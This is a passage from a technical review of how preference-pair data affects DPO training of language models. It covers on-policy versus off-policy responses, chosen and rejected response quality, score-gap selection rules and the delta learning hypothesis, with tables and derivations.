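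| Checkpoint | Win rate before | Change with UltraFeedback responses | Change with own responses | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B SFT | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| Zephyr after a round on UltraFeedback | 20.8% | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
| Zephyr after a round on its own responses | 13.7% | +8.5 | +5.5 | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B SFT | 5.4% | +1.8 | −0.6 | 35% |
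| Phi-2 SFT (2.7B) | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |
| Pythia 6.9B SFT | 1.8% | −0.5 | −0.8 | 22% |

The order of the rounds made a large difference for Zephyr. It reached 33.3% when trained on UltraFeedback and then on its own responses, but only 22.2% in the reverse order. Two rounds on UltraFeedback gave 23.8%, and two on its own responses gave 19.2%.

Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing alignment into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model hasn't yet learned what the labeller favours, so it learns most from varied responses. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it has learned the broad pattern of the labeller's preferences and needs high-quality responses. On their account, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was already in the second stage, Phi-2 stayed in the first, and Zephyr moved from the first to the second during its round on UltraFeedback.

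They tested the explanation by training Zephyr on pairs sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but both responses in a pair come from one model, so they vary less than UltraFeedback's. The responses were also good, since GPT-4 Turbo preferred a randomly picked one to UltraFeedback's chosen response 58.8% of the time after a correction for length. Zephyr's SFT checkpoint still gained only 5.4 points from the Llama pairs, compared with 12.7 from UltraFeedback. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, it gained 8.6 points from the Llama pairs and 3.0 from further training on UltraFeedback.

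This is good evidence that better responses don't always make better training data, and that the kind of data that helps a model most changes during training. It is weaker evidence for two distinct stages, because the team ran this test only on Zephyr. The two datasets may also differ in ways other than variety and quality.

### A test to run before training

To decide which stage a model is in, the team compares its responses with the dataset's.

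1. Sample two responses from the current model for each prompt.

2. Have the preference model compare each of them with each of the two responses in the dataset, which makes four comparisons per prompt.

3. Count the wins over all prompts. If the model's own responses win more than half, train on them. Otherwise, train on the dataset's responses.

The team used 2,000 prompts and estimated that this took about 3% of the compute needed for one pass of DPO training. The published formula for the resulting score swaps the two counts. The scores fit both the algorithm and the results if they are read as the share of wins that went to the model's own responses.

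The test identified the better data for 14 of the 15 checkpoints, including all the second-round ones. Most of the solid evidence comes from Llama and Zephyr, where the gaps between the two kinds of data ranged from 3 to 13 points. For the other three models, the gaps never exceeded 2.4 points, and some were far too small to distinguish from chance.

Zephyr was the exception after a round of training on its own responses. PairRM preferred its responses 58% of the time, yet training on UltraFeedback helped it more. The team then used GPT-4 Turbo to compare Zephyr's responses with only the chosen responses in UltraFeedback. Zephyr's length-controlled win rate was 46%, which correctly favored UltraFeedback. Comparing against only the chosen responses is a stricter test, and a second judge guards against the first one's biases.

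The test was also unreliable in Llama's second round when the team replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, an older loss for preference pairs. After a round on UltraFeedback, the test result favored training on Llama's own responses, but doing so cut the model's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two losses is responsible, but they don't identify the exact cause. On-policy data is therefore worth trying when the test favors it, but it may not help.

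### A multilingual comparison

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, argue more strongly for on-policy data. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages and sampled 64 responses per prompt from EuroLLM-9B, the model they wanted to train. A reward model scored the responses, and they trained EuroLLM-9B on one pair per prompt with DPO. They then trained the same model on pairs of responses from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model.

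On EuroEval, a set of reading, knowledge and language tests, the off-policy pairs improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points in any language, while the on-policy pairs improved it by up to 3.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from the source of the responses, not their quality.

The experiment can't support that conclusion. EuroLLM-9B scores much higher than aya-3B (65.0 against 48.4 on the Danish tests, for example), so the off-policy responses from aya-3B were probably worse. The team also sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM-9B at 0.7. A low temperature makes repeated samples more alike, which leaves less difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

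The gap is also small. When the team trained on all seven languages together, the average gain was 0.4 points with on-policy pairs and 0.2 with off-policy pairs. The off-policy pairs did better on Danish (+1.7 against +1.1) and Italian (−0.1 against −1.3). EuroLLM-9B's developers had already given it instruction training, so these gains come from further training of a finished model.

Sampling new responses during training did not help in this study. On the Danish tests, DPO on a fixed set of on-policy pairs raised EuroLLM-9B's score by about 0.6 points, while a version that kept generating and scoring new responses stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to exploit the reward model's errors. However, they were limited to 16 samples per prompt for this version and tried it in only one language.

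### Mixing the model's responses with others

A developer can mix sources within one dataset. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% or 20% of the pairs in two UltraFeedback datasets with pairs that included a response from Tülu 3 8B SFT, their starting checkpoint. The table shows results for the two benchmarks that changed most clearly in the mix with high-quality chosen responses, and for TruthfulQA, which fell.

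| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0% | 34.5% | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| High quality | 10% | 39.4% | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| High quality | 20% | 39.2% | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Low quality | 0% | 25.8% | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Low quality | 10% | 27.7% | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Low quality | 20% | 27.4% | 79.6 | 56.2 |

With high-quality chosen responses, a 10% share added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, about twice the standard error of the difference between two independent scores. Doubling the share added nothing more. With low-quality chosen responses, the gain was only 1.9 points, and it may be lower because the 25.8% baseline comes from a dataset with weaker chosen responses than those in the mixed datasets. The dataset with the same average quality as the mixed ones scored 26.7%, which would reduce the gain to 1.0 point.

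Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data adds to the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for poor ones. The paper describes the construction of the mixed pairs in two different ways, and which one is correct affects this conclusion. According to the algorithm in the appendix, the model writes eight responses and a reward model picks the best, which becomes the new chosen response if it scores higher than the dataset's chosen one and the rejected response otherwise. But the main text and the dataset statistics imply that the chosen responses never changed.

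If the algorithm describes the method correctly, part of the gain could come from better chosen responses, whereas the main text implies that all of it comes from using the model's own text as the rejected response. The results don't show which description is correct. The algorithm would probably have replaced more of the chosen responses in the low-quality dataset, where they were easier to beat, but that dataset gained less.

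He and colleagues tested much larger shares on the same checkpoint. For each prompt, they collected four responses from Tülu 3 8B SFT and four from other models, then built pairs in different ways with the same mix of score gaps. The best method paired one on-policy response with each of the four off-policy ones. It beat purely off-policy pairs by 1.4 points on average and purely on-policy pairs by 2.6, so using only other models' responses worked slightly better than using only the checkpoint's own.

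The percentages in the two studies measure different things. A 10% share for Pan and colleagues means one pair in ten contains an on-policy response, so 5% of all responses are on-policy. In He and colleagues' best mixture, every pair contains one, so half of all responses are on-policy. Pan and colleagues stopped at 20% because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data can make training unstable, so their results don't rule out a larger share.

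### Both sources on both sides of the pair

Mixing works only if the source of a response doesn't reveal its label. In the best mixture, the on-policy response could be either chosen or rejected. He et al. then built two datasets with the same half-and-half mix, but the on-policy response was always chosen in one and always rejected in the other. WildBench, one of their three benchmarks here, consists of difficult requests from real users.

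| On-policy response | ArenaHard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training (SFT model) | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Chosen or rejected, depending on its score | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| Always rejected | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |

He and colleagues suggest that the model learned to separate the responses by style, as may have happened with GPT-4 Turbo's unrevised answers. In the last row, the average fell only 1 point below the SFT model's, and the whole drop came from LiveBench, though they call the result a catastrophic collapse. Training on these pairs still missed nearly all of the possible gain.

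Pan and colleagues got a very different result from what looks like the same setup. They used the best UltraFeedback responses as chosen and the model's own as rejected, and Tülu 3 8B SFT rose from 12.7% to 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2. This may be because they sampled new rejected responses from the current model throughout training, while He and colleagues used a fixed set. Once the model stops producing a pattern, new samples no longer contain it and training stops penalizing it, whereas training on a fixed set continues to penalize it. Neither team tested this explanation, and the two studies used different benchmarks.

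### Score gaps and absolute scores

The gap between the two responses' scores matters as well as their source. He and colleagues grouped pairs by this gap, using the judge's scores, which ran from 0 to 9. On average, training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave results 1.3 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.4 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of 4 or more.

A gap of 1 is often just noise in the judge's scores. With a gap of 4 or more, the rejected response can score at most 5. A capable model may rarely write anything that bad, so it learns little from avoiding it.

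They also compared pairs by the score of the chosen response, keeping the mix of score gaps between chosen and rejected responses the same. Pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 beat those whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.4 points on average, and by 17.1 on ArenaHard. A pair scored 9 and 7 is therefore much more useful than one scored 5 and 3.

When He and colleagues applied these rules one after another to a dataset of 14,000 pairs, the gains were smaller. Moderate gaps added 0.45 points to the average over five benchmarks, high chosen scores added another 1.36, and mixing on-policy with off-policy responses added another 0.65. They report no repeated runs, so the gains of 0.45 and 0.65 points could be due to chance.

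### Picking a pair from many samples

A developer who samples many responses to one prompt needs only two of them for a preference pair. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that the obvious method, pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, can produce worse models as the number of samples grows.

The lowest score becomes more extreme as more responses are sampled. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 8 samples is on average 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 64 is 2.3 below, and the lowest of 1,000 is 3.2 below. Responses that score this low may be empty, in the wrong language or stuck in a loop. DPO easily separates them from a good response, after which the pair provides almost no training signal.

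Xiao and colleagues keep the highest-scoring response as the chosen one but aim for a fixed point in the distribution for the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues, who used the rule for their multilingual pairs, write it as

$$y_w = \arg\max_{y} R(x,y), \qquad y_l = \arg\min_{y} \big|R(x,y) - (\mu_x - 2\sigma_x)\big|$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for prompt $x$. The rejected response is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the mean.

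Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a prompt, with these invented scores:

| Score | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of responses | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so the target is $5 - 2 \times 3 = -1$. The rule pairs the response that scored 8 with the one that scored −1. Pairing the best response with the worst would have used the one that scored −4. If the worst response had scored −10 instead, the target would have dropped to about −3.8, but the response that scored −1 would still have been the closest to it.

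With few samples, the rule changes little. The lowest of eight scores is seldom as low as the target of two standard deviations below the mean, so it is usually the closest to it. Even with 64 normally distributed scores, only one or two fall below the target on average. The rule matters most when a model occasionally produces a response far worse than the rest. Zhang and colleagues used 64 samples because Xiao and colleagues had found little improvement beyond about 60.

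The exact rank of the rejected response may not be critical. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which pairing the best response with a random one did about as well as pairing it with the worst. Drawing more samples raises the expected score of the chosen response, regardless of how the rejected one is picked.

### Weak and strong starting checkpoints

Whether a checkpoint counts as weak depends on the dataset. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was strong next to the 2023 models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses, but it could be weak next to the models behind a newer dataset. Changing the model or the dataset therefore means comparing the model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses again.

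If the dataset's responses usually beat the model's own, the evidence favours starting with the dataset's. All four SFT checkpoints that Sun and colleagues tested did better when trained on UltraFeedback than on their own responses, although the difference was large only for Zephyr. A second round of training on new samples from the improved model is worth trying, since it gave Zephyr its best result. However, Phi-2, which was still weak after its first round, got slightly worse after a second.

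If the model's own answers are usually preferred, on-policy pairs are the better starting point. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained more from them in both rounds of DPO, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also found that they produced larger gains on that model. But the model had already been through Meta's preference training, so neither result measures a gain over SFT.

Tülu 3 8B SFT falls between these cases, and it did best on mixed pairs in which either source could supply the chosen response. A developer who can't tell which case a checkpoint fits can start with mixed pairs. None of the models in these experiments had more than 9 billion parameters, so a team with a much larger model should first compare the options in a small training run.

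## Which part of the data produces the gain

Pan and colleagues argue that the gain from DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on the rejected ones. In their experiments on Tülu 3 8B SFT, better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by up to 10.7 points, while worse rejected responses raised it by up to 2.9. But chosen quality can't be the whole explanation, because another team got an equally large gain from the same checkpoint with pairs written entirely by two small models, the better of which was only about as strong as the checkpoint.

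### The distribution that DPO aims for

The theoretical argument starts from the distribution that would minimise the DPO loss. For a fixed prompt $x$, let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the probability that $y$ is the chosen response in the dataset and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ the probability that it is the rejected one. Assume that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently.

Take any two responses $a$ and $b$. The dataset prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$ and $b$ to $a$ with probability $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss on these pairs is lowest when the model's predicted preference matches their actual proportions:

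$$\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_a - \Delta_b)\big) = \frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b) + \pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

Undoing the logistic function gives

$$\beta(\Delta_a - \Delta_b) = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

This holds for every $a$ and $b$ if $\beta\Delta_y$ equals $\log(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y))$ plus a constant. Since $\Delta_y$ is the change in log-probability from the reference model, the best possible model is

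$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Pan and colleagues reach the same formula by differentiating the loss. It does not require the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose.

Suppose there are only three possible responses, A, B and C, with quality 1, 2 and 3. The reference model wrote the rejected responses, so they follow its distribution.

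| Distribution | A | B | C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and rejected | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| Chosen | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| DPO optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| DPO optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 2.72 |
| DPO optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The ratios of chosen to rejected probability are 0.4, 1 and 2.5. With $\beta = 1$, multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives the chosen distribution. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ratios are squared first, so the products are 0.08, 0.30 and 1.25, which give the values in the table after rescaling.

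Pan and colleagues use the $\beta = 1$ case to argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. The other rows don't fit that claim. The paper's own experiments use $\beta = 0.1$, which raises the ratios to the tenth power and makes the optimum much better than the average chosen response. The formula implies only that the model cannot learn to give a response that never appears as chosen.

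Preference training can improve a model even when the chosen responses are worse than its own. Suppose responses A, B and C have quality scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for an average quality of 2.30. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among the chosen responses (average 1.70) and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 among the rejected ones (average 1.40). With $\beta = 1$, the optimal probabilities are about 0.09, 0.28 and 0.63, which raises the average quality to 2.54. SFT on the same chosen responses would lower it towards 1.70.

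The formula also gives chosen and rejected probabilities equal weight, since it depends only on their ratio. Pan and colleagues explain why rejected responses might still matter less by comparing two rejected distributions that differ only on responses that are rare in the chosen data. If a response makes up 1% of the chosen data, it hardly matters whether it makes up 20% or 40% of the rejected data, because the ratio is tiny in both cases. But if it makes up 1% of the rejected data, the ratio is 1 and the model keeps producing it. So the theory does not show which side of the pair matters more.

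They also prove that a DPO update does not change the probability of a response that is absent from the dataset. The proof assumes that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately. In a neural network, the same weights produce all responses, so training on one changes the probability of others. Almost every long response a trained model writes is absent from its training data, and DPO would be of little use if it could not affect such responses.

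### Changing one side of the pair

Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them as best, high, medium, low and worst with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, the reward model that He and colleagues also tested. They then paired responses of different ranks. The table shows results for the 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, with the average reward scores of the chosen and rejected responses.

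| Chosen / rejected | Reward scores | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | −4.90 / −8.54 | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 / −8.54 | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | −3.22 / −8.54 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | −0.93 / −8.54 | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
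| Best / low | −0.93 / −4.90 | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | −0.93 / −4.18 | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | −0.93 / −3.22 | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen response helped more than worsening the rejected one. Raising the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9, even though the rejected response's reward changed more (5.3 points versus 4.0). Pairs with a best chosen response and a high rejected one also beat high/worst pairs by 2.7 points, despite having less than half the reward gap.

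The results differed on the other four benchmarks, where the same changes raised the average by 2.9 points when made to the chosen response and by 2.2 when made to the rejected one. On GSM8K and IFEval, changing the rejected response had the slightly larger effect.

Pan and colleagues report that scores rise universally as the chosen response improves but show no steady trend as the rejected response changes. On UltraFeedback, however, scores rise at every step on three of the five benchmarks as the chosen response improves (AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and TruthfulQA), and also on three as the rejected response gets worse (AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval). Many of these increases are smaller than the likely noise, so neither pattern is strong evidence by itself.

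With 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, the choice of rejected response mattered little. Improving the chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.2 to 20.9, while the four choices of rejected response gave scores between 19.2 and 20.9 in no clear order. All of these datasets lowered the IFEval score, even the one with the best chosen responses.

Training on the low/worst pairs, which had the weakest chosen responses on UltraFeedback, still raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 13.1 points, compared with 23.8 for the best/worst pairs. Better chosen responses therefore increased an already large gain.

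### Separating quality from the gap

Improving the chosen response while keeping the rejected one fixed also widens the gap between them. Pan and colleagues built six more UltraFeedback datasets to separate the effect of a better chosen response from the effect of a wider gap.

| Dataset | Chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, high quality | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| Same chosen responses, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
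| Small gap, high quality | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Same chosen responses, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Large gap, low quality | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Small gap, low quality | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

When the gap between chosen and rejected responses was about the same, higher-quality chosen responses added 8.7 points in the large-gap datasets and 7.1 in the small-gap ones. A wider gap added only 1.4 and 0.8 points when the chosen responses were identical. Quality also mattered more on MMLU and IFEval, where it added 1.4 to 3.1 points and a wider gap added less than 1.

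In a third comparison, the paper attributes 3.0 to 4.6 points to the gap "with chosen quality held constant". Chosen quality still varies, because the large-gap and small-gap datasets being compared within each quality level have chosen scores that differ by 0.6 and 1.4 points. The pairs with identical chosen responses are therefore the cleaner test of the gap's effect.

This experiment is the best evidence for the claim, but it has two limits. First, it keeps the gap constant, so the rejected response has to improve along with the chosen one, and the 7.1 to 8.7 points measure the effect of improving both. Second, none of the datasets has an average gap near zero. If a model needs some minimum contrast between the responses but benefits little from more, every dataset here may already have had enough.

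### What supervised training on the chosen responses recovers

Leaving out the rejected responses is a more direct way to measure their contribution. Pan and colleagues did this by training the SFT model further on only the best responses (an SFT-on-chosen control). They also ran online DPO, with the best responses as chosen and new samples from the current model as rejected. The table shows how these two methods and ordinary DPO on best/worst pairs changed results relative to the SFT model.

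| Prompts and training | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, SFT on chosen | +23.1 | +10.3 | +2.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| UltraFeedback, online DPO | +24.9 | +11.2 | +2.9 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| UltraFeedback, best/worst DPO | +23.8 | +15.4 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +3.1 |
| Open Assistant 2, SFT on chosen | +6.0 | +0.1 | +1.9 | −1.7 | −2.8 |
| Open Assistant 2, online DPO | +6.3 | +0.7 | +1.8 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
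| Open Assistant 2, best/worst DPO | +8.2 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +0.7 | −2.0 |

On AlpacaEval 2, SFT on the chosen responses recovered 23.1 of the 23.8 points that DPO gained from UltraFeedback, or 97%. With Open Assistant 2, it recovered 6.0 of 8.2 points, or 73%. Reporting only the DPO result on UltraFeedback would therefore greatly overstate how much of the gain came from preference training.

The share of the gain that SFT recovers depends on the skill, however. For UltraFeedback, SFT recovered about three-quarters of the gain on GSM8K and two-thirds of the gain on TruthfulQA. IFEval and MMLU improved only with best/worst DPO, which raised IFEval by 3.1 points. The evidence is firmer for MMLU because its test set has about 14,000 questions. The 3.2-point difference between DPO and SFT on MMLU is more than five standard errors, even without a paired test, whereas the 3.3-point difference on IFEval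 is little more than one.

So the rejected responses contributed something, but AlpacaEval 2 was the wrong benchmark for measuring it. A judge that compares open-ended replies may reward tone, detail and layout, which a model can learn from good examples through SFT. To recognize which of two plausible replies breaks an instruction, a model may need to see both, though the experiment does not test that explanation.

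### Why online DPO behaves like supervised training

In the table, online DPO is much closer to SFT on the chosen responses than to best/worst DPO. Pan and colleagues predicted this from the DPO gradient.

At the start of training, the gradient's upward and downward pushes have equal weight. The rejected responses come from the current model, and the average downward push over such samples is zero:

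$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

The last step follows because the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a model gives response A half the time. Half of the samples are then A, and each of them lowers A's probability. Each of the other samples lowers the probability of some other response, which raises A's by the same amount. These changes cancel on average, leaving only the increase in the probability of the chosen responses, which is what SFT does.

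As the model moves away from its starting point, the weights stop being equal. Approximating $\sigma(z)$ by $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 z$ adds a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

The approximation is accurate when $\beta$ times the gap in log-probability changes is small. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 5, the true weight is 0.38 and the approximate weight is 0.375. With a gap of 50, which is possible for long responses, the true weight is 0.007 and the approximate weight is −0.75.

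The argument requires sampling new rejected responses throughout training, because the downward pushes stop cancelling out once a fixed set no longer matches the model's outputs. It therefore doesn't cover ordinary DPO on a public dataset.

### Gains from pairs of weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that the quality of the chosen responses limits how much a model can improve. It proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, the "delta", even when both are worse than what the model already writes.

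One experiment used UltraFeedback without the responses from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SFT lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1 and DPO raised it to 64.5. Both starting checkpoints are Instruct models, so the DPO gains are not gains over an SFT-only checkpoint, and the 8B model's gain is only 0.6 points.

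Geng and colleagues show the mechanism more clearly in a toy experiment. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, whose replies averaged 5.9 bold section headings, on responses with fewer headings.

| Training | Headings per reply |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings against 3 | 6.1 |

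SFT moved the model towards the examples. DPO trained it to use more headings, and it went far beyond anything in the data, reaching 81 headings, with nearly every word a heading. The experiment contradicts the idea that DPO can promote only responses in its dataset. It also shows that extrapolation is not always desirable.

For the main test, Geng and colleagues used Tülu 3 8B SFT and the 271,000 prompts of the Tülu 3 preference data. They paired responses from two small models in the same family and always marked the larger model's response as preferred, instead of having GPT-4o choose among responses from strong models. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

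| Training data for DPO | Chosen writer's own average | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | – | 63.0 |

The best pair of small models matched the original data, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. Training on the pair's data raised the SFT model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.2 to 36.1, about twice the 17.8 that Qwen 2.5 3B itself scores. This gain of 23.9 points is close to the 23.8 points Pan and colleagues got from their best chosen responses, though the prompts and evaluation settings differ.

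Labelling the responses also seems to require little skill. When GPT-4o relabelled the best small pair's responses, it agreed with the rule of preferring the larger model 80.5% of the time. Training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, against 63.4 for the rule, so the rule did as well as a strong judge even though it does not depend on the content of the responses. By contrast, Ivison and colleagues had concluded from their comparison of public datasets that the quality of the labels matters more than the quality of the responses.

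### How much contrast is enough

Geng and colleagues then trained the same checkpoint on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses on a scale from 1 to 5. The final score rose with the gap between the paired models' ratings until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off.

The strength of the model that wrote the chosen responses also mattered, up to a point. Responses from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the checkpoint, gave a smaller gain than their gap predicted. Once the model was about as good as the checkpoint, using a stronger one added little. SFT, by contrast, improved the checkpoint only when the responses came from a stronger model, and the gain grew with that model's strength. Even SFT on the 72B model's responses gained less than DPO with the 3B model's, but the checkpoint, Tülu 3 8B SFT, had already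 been trained on responses from people and GPT-4o, which may have left less for further SFT to add.

Two datasets made the checkpoint worse. Both paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected responses from the 32B or 14B model. If the quality of the chosen responses were enough, these datasets should have been among the best. During training, the probabilities of both responses fell, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the checkpoint to avoid good answers. That fits DPO's loss, which depends only on the gap between the two responses.

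They also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. The classifier is a vector $\theta_0$, and its accuracy depends on the angle between $\theta_0$ and the correct vector $\theta^*$. Training it to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves it along the difference between the teachers' vectors. If $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with $\theta^*$, the student can improve when

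$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle$$

Here $e_0$ is the student's error and $e_\Delta$ is the difference between the teachers' errors, where a model's error is the part of its normalised vector perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The left side is the useful signal, and the right side measures how much the teachers' errors reinforce the student's.

Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. The cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the left side is about 0.096. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, random errors almost cancel, so the right side is typically about 0.013. Following the difference between the teachers therefore still improves the student, even though both are worse than it is. The calculation assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions, but two language models can differ in the same way on thousands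 of prompts.

### When style gives the label away

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested that weakness with pairs in which one model always writes the chosen response and another the rejected one. For a feature such as bullet points, which appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen writer's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected writer's, the accuracy of guessing the label from that feature alone is

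$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the chosen writer uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the rejected writer in 40%, a model that uses only the presence of bullet points can identify the chosen response 70% of the time. More data from the same two writers doesn't change this, because their habits stay the same. A judge that chooses among many writers weakens the pattern, since each writer is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected.

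Curci and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B SFT on responses from many models, with preferences labelled by a judge, and the model's average score over four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. They then kept the prompts but replaced the responses with pairs from two models, treating the larger model's response as the preferred one. Across several such pairs of models, the average score fell by 0.14 points.

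Length partly explains the poor results for some pairs. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's 82% of the time, whereas the chosen response was longer in 55% of the judge-labelled pairs. But pairs from two OLMo 2 models had almost no length difference and still gave poor results. On maths answers from one such pair of models, a classifier that used only formatting ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time, and it did so every time for another pair of models.

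The models trained on single pairs also learned to tell chosen responses from rejected ones much more accurately than those trained on judge-labelled data, yet their benchmark scores did not improve. This is consistent with the models learning a shortcut based on style differences, but Curci and colleagues did not remove those differences and retrain, so the cause remains unproven.

An indirect test used responses from nine models, with benchmark scores determining which model's response was preferred. Three of the four chat models gained more from this data than from single pairs (Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8), but Mistral 7B did not. All four gained less than they did from the judge-labelled data.

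These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who succeeded with small pairs. One such pair, Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, also raised OLMo 2 7B SFT from 50.0 to 55.0. The benchmarks don't explain the conflict, because the 7B model gained an average of 6.1 points on versions of the four benchmarks that Curci and colleagues used for OLMo 2 1B. The studies also differ in the size of the trained model, the choice of writers and the training settings, and neither shows which of these differences matters.

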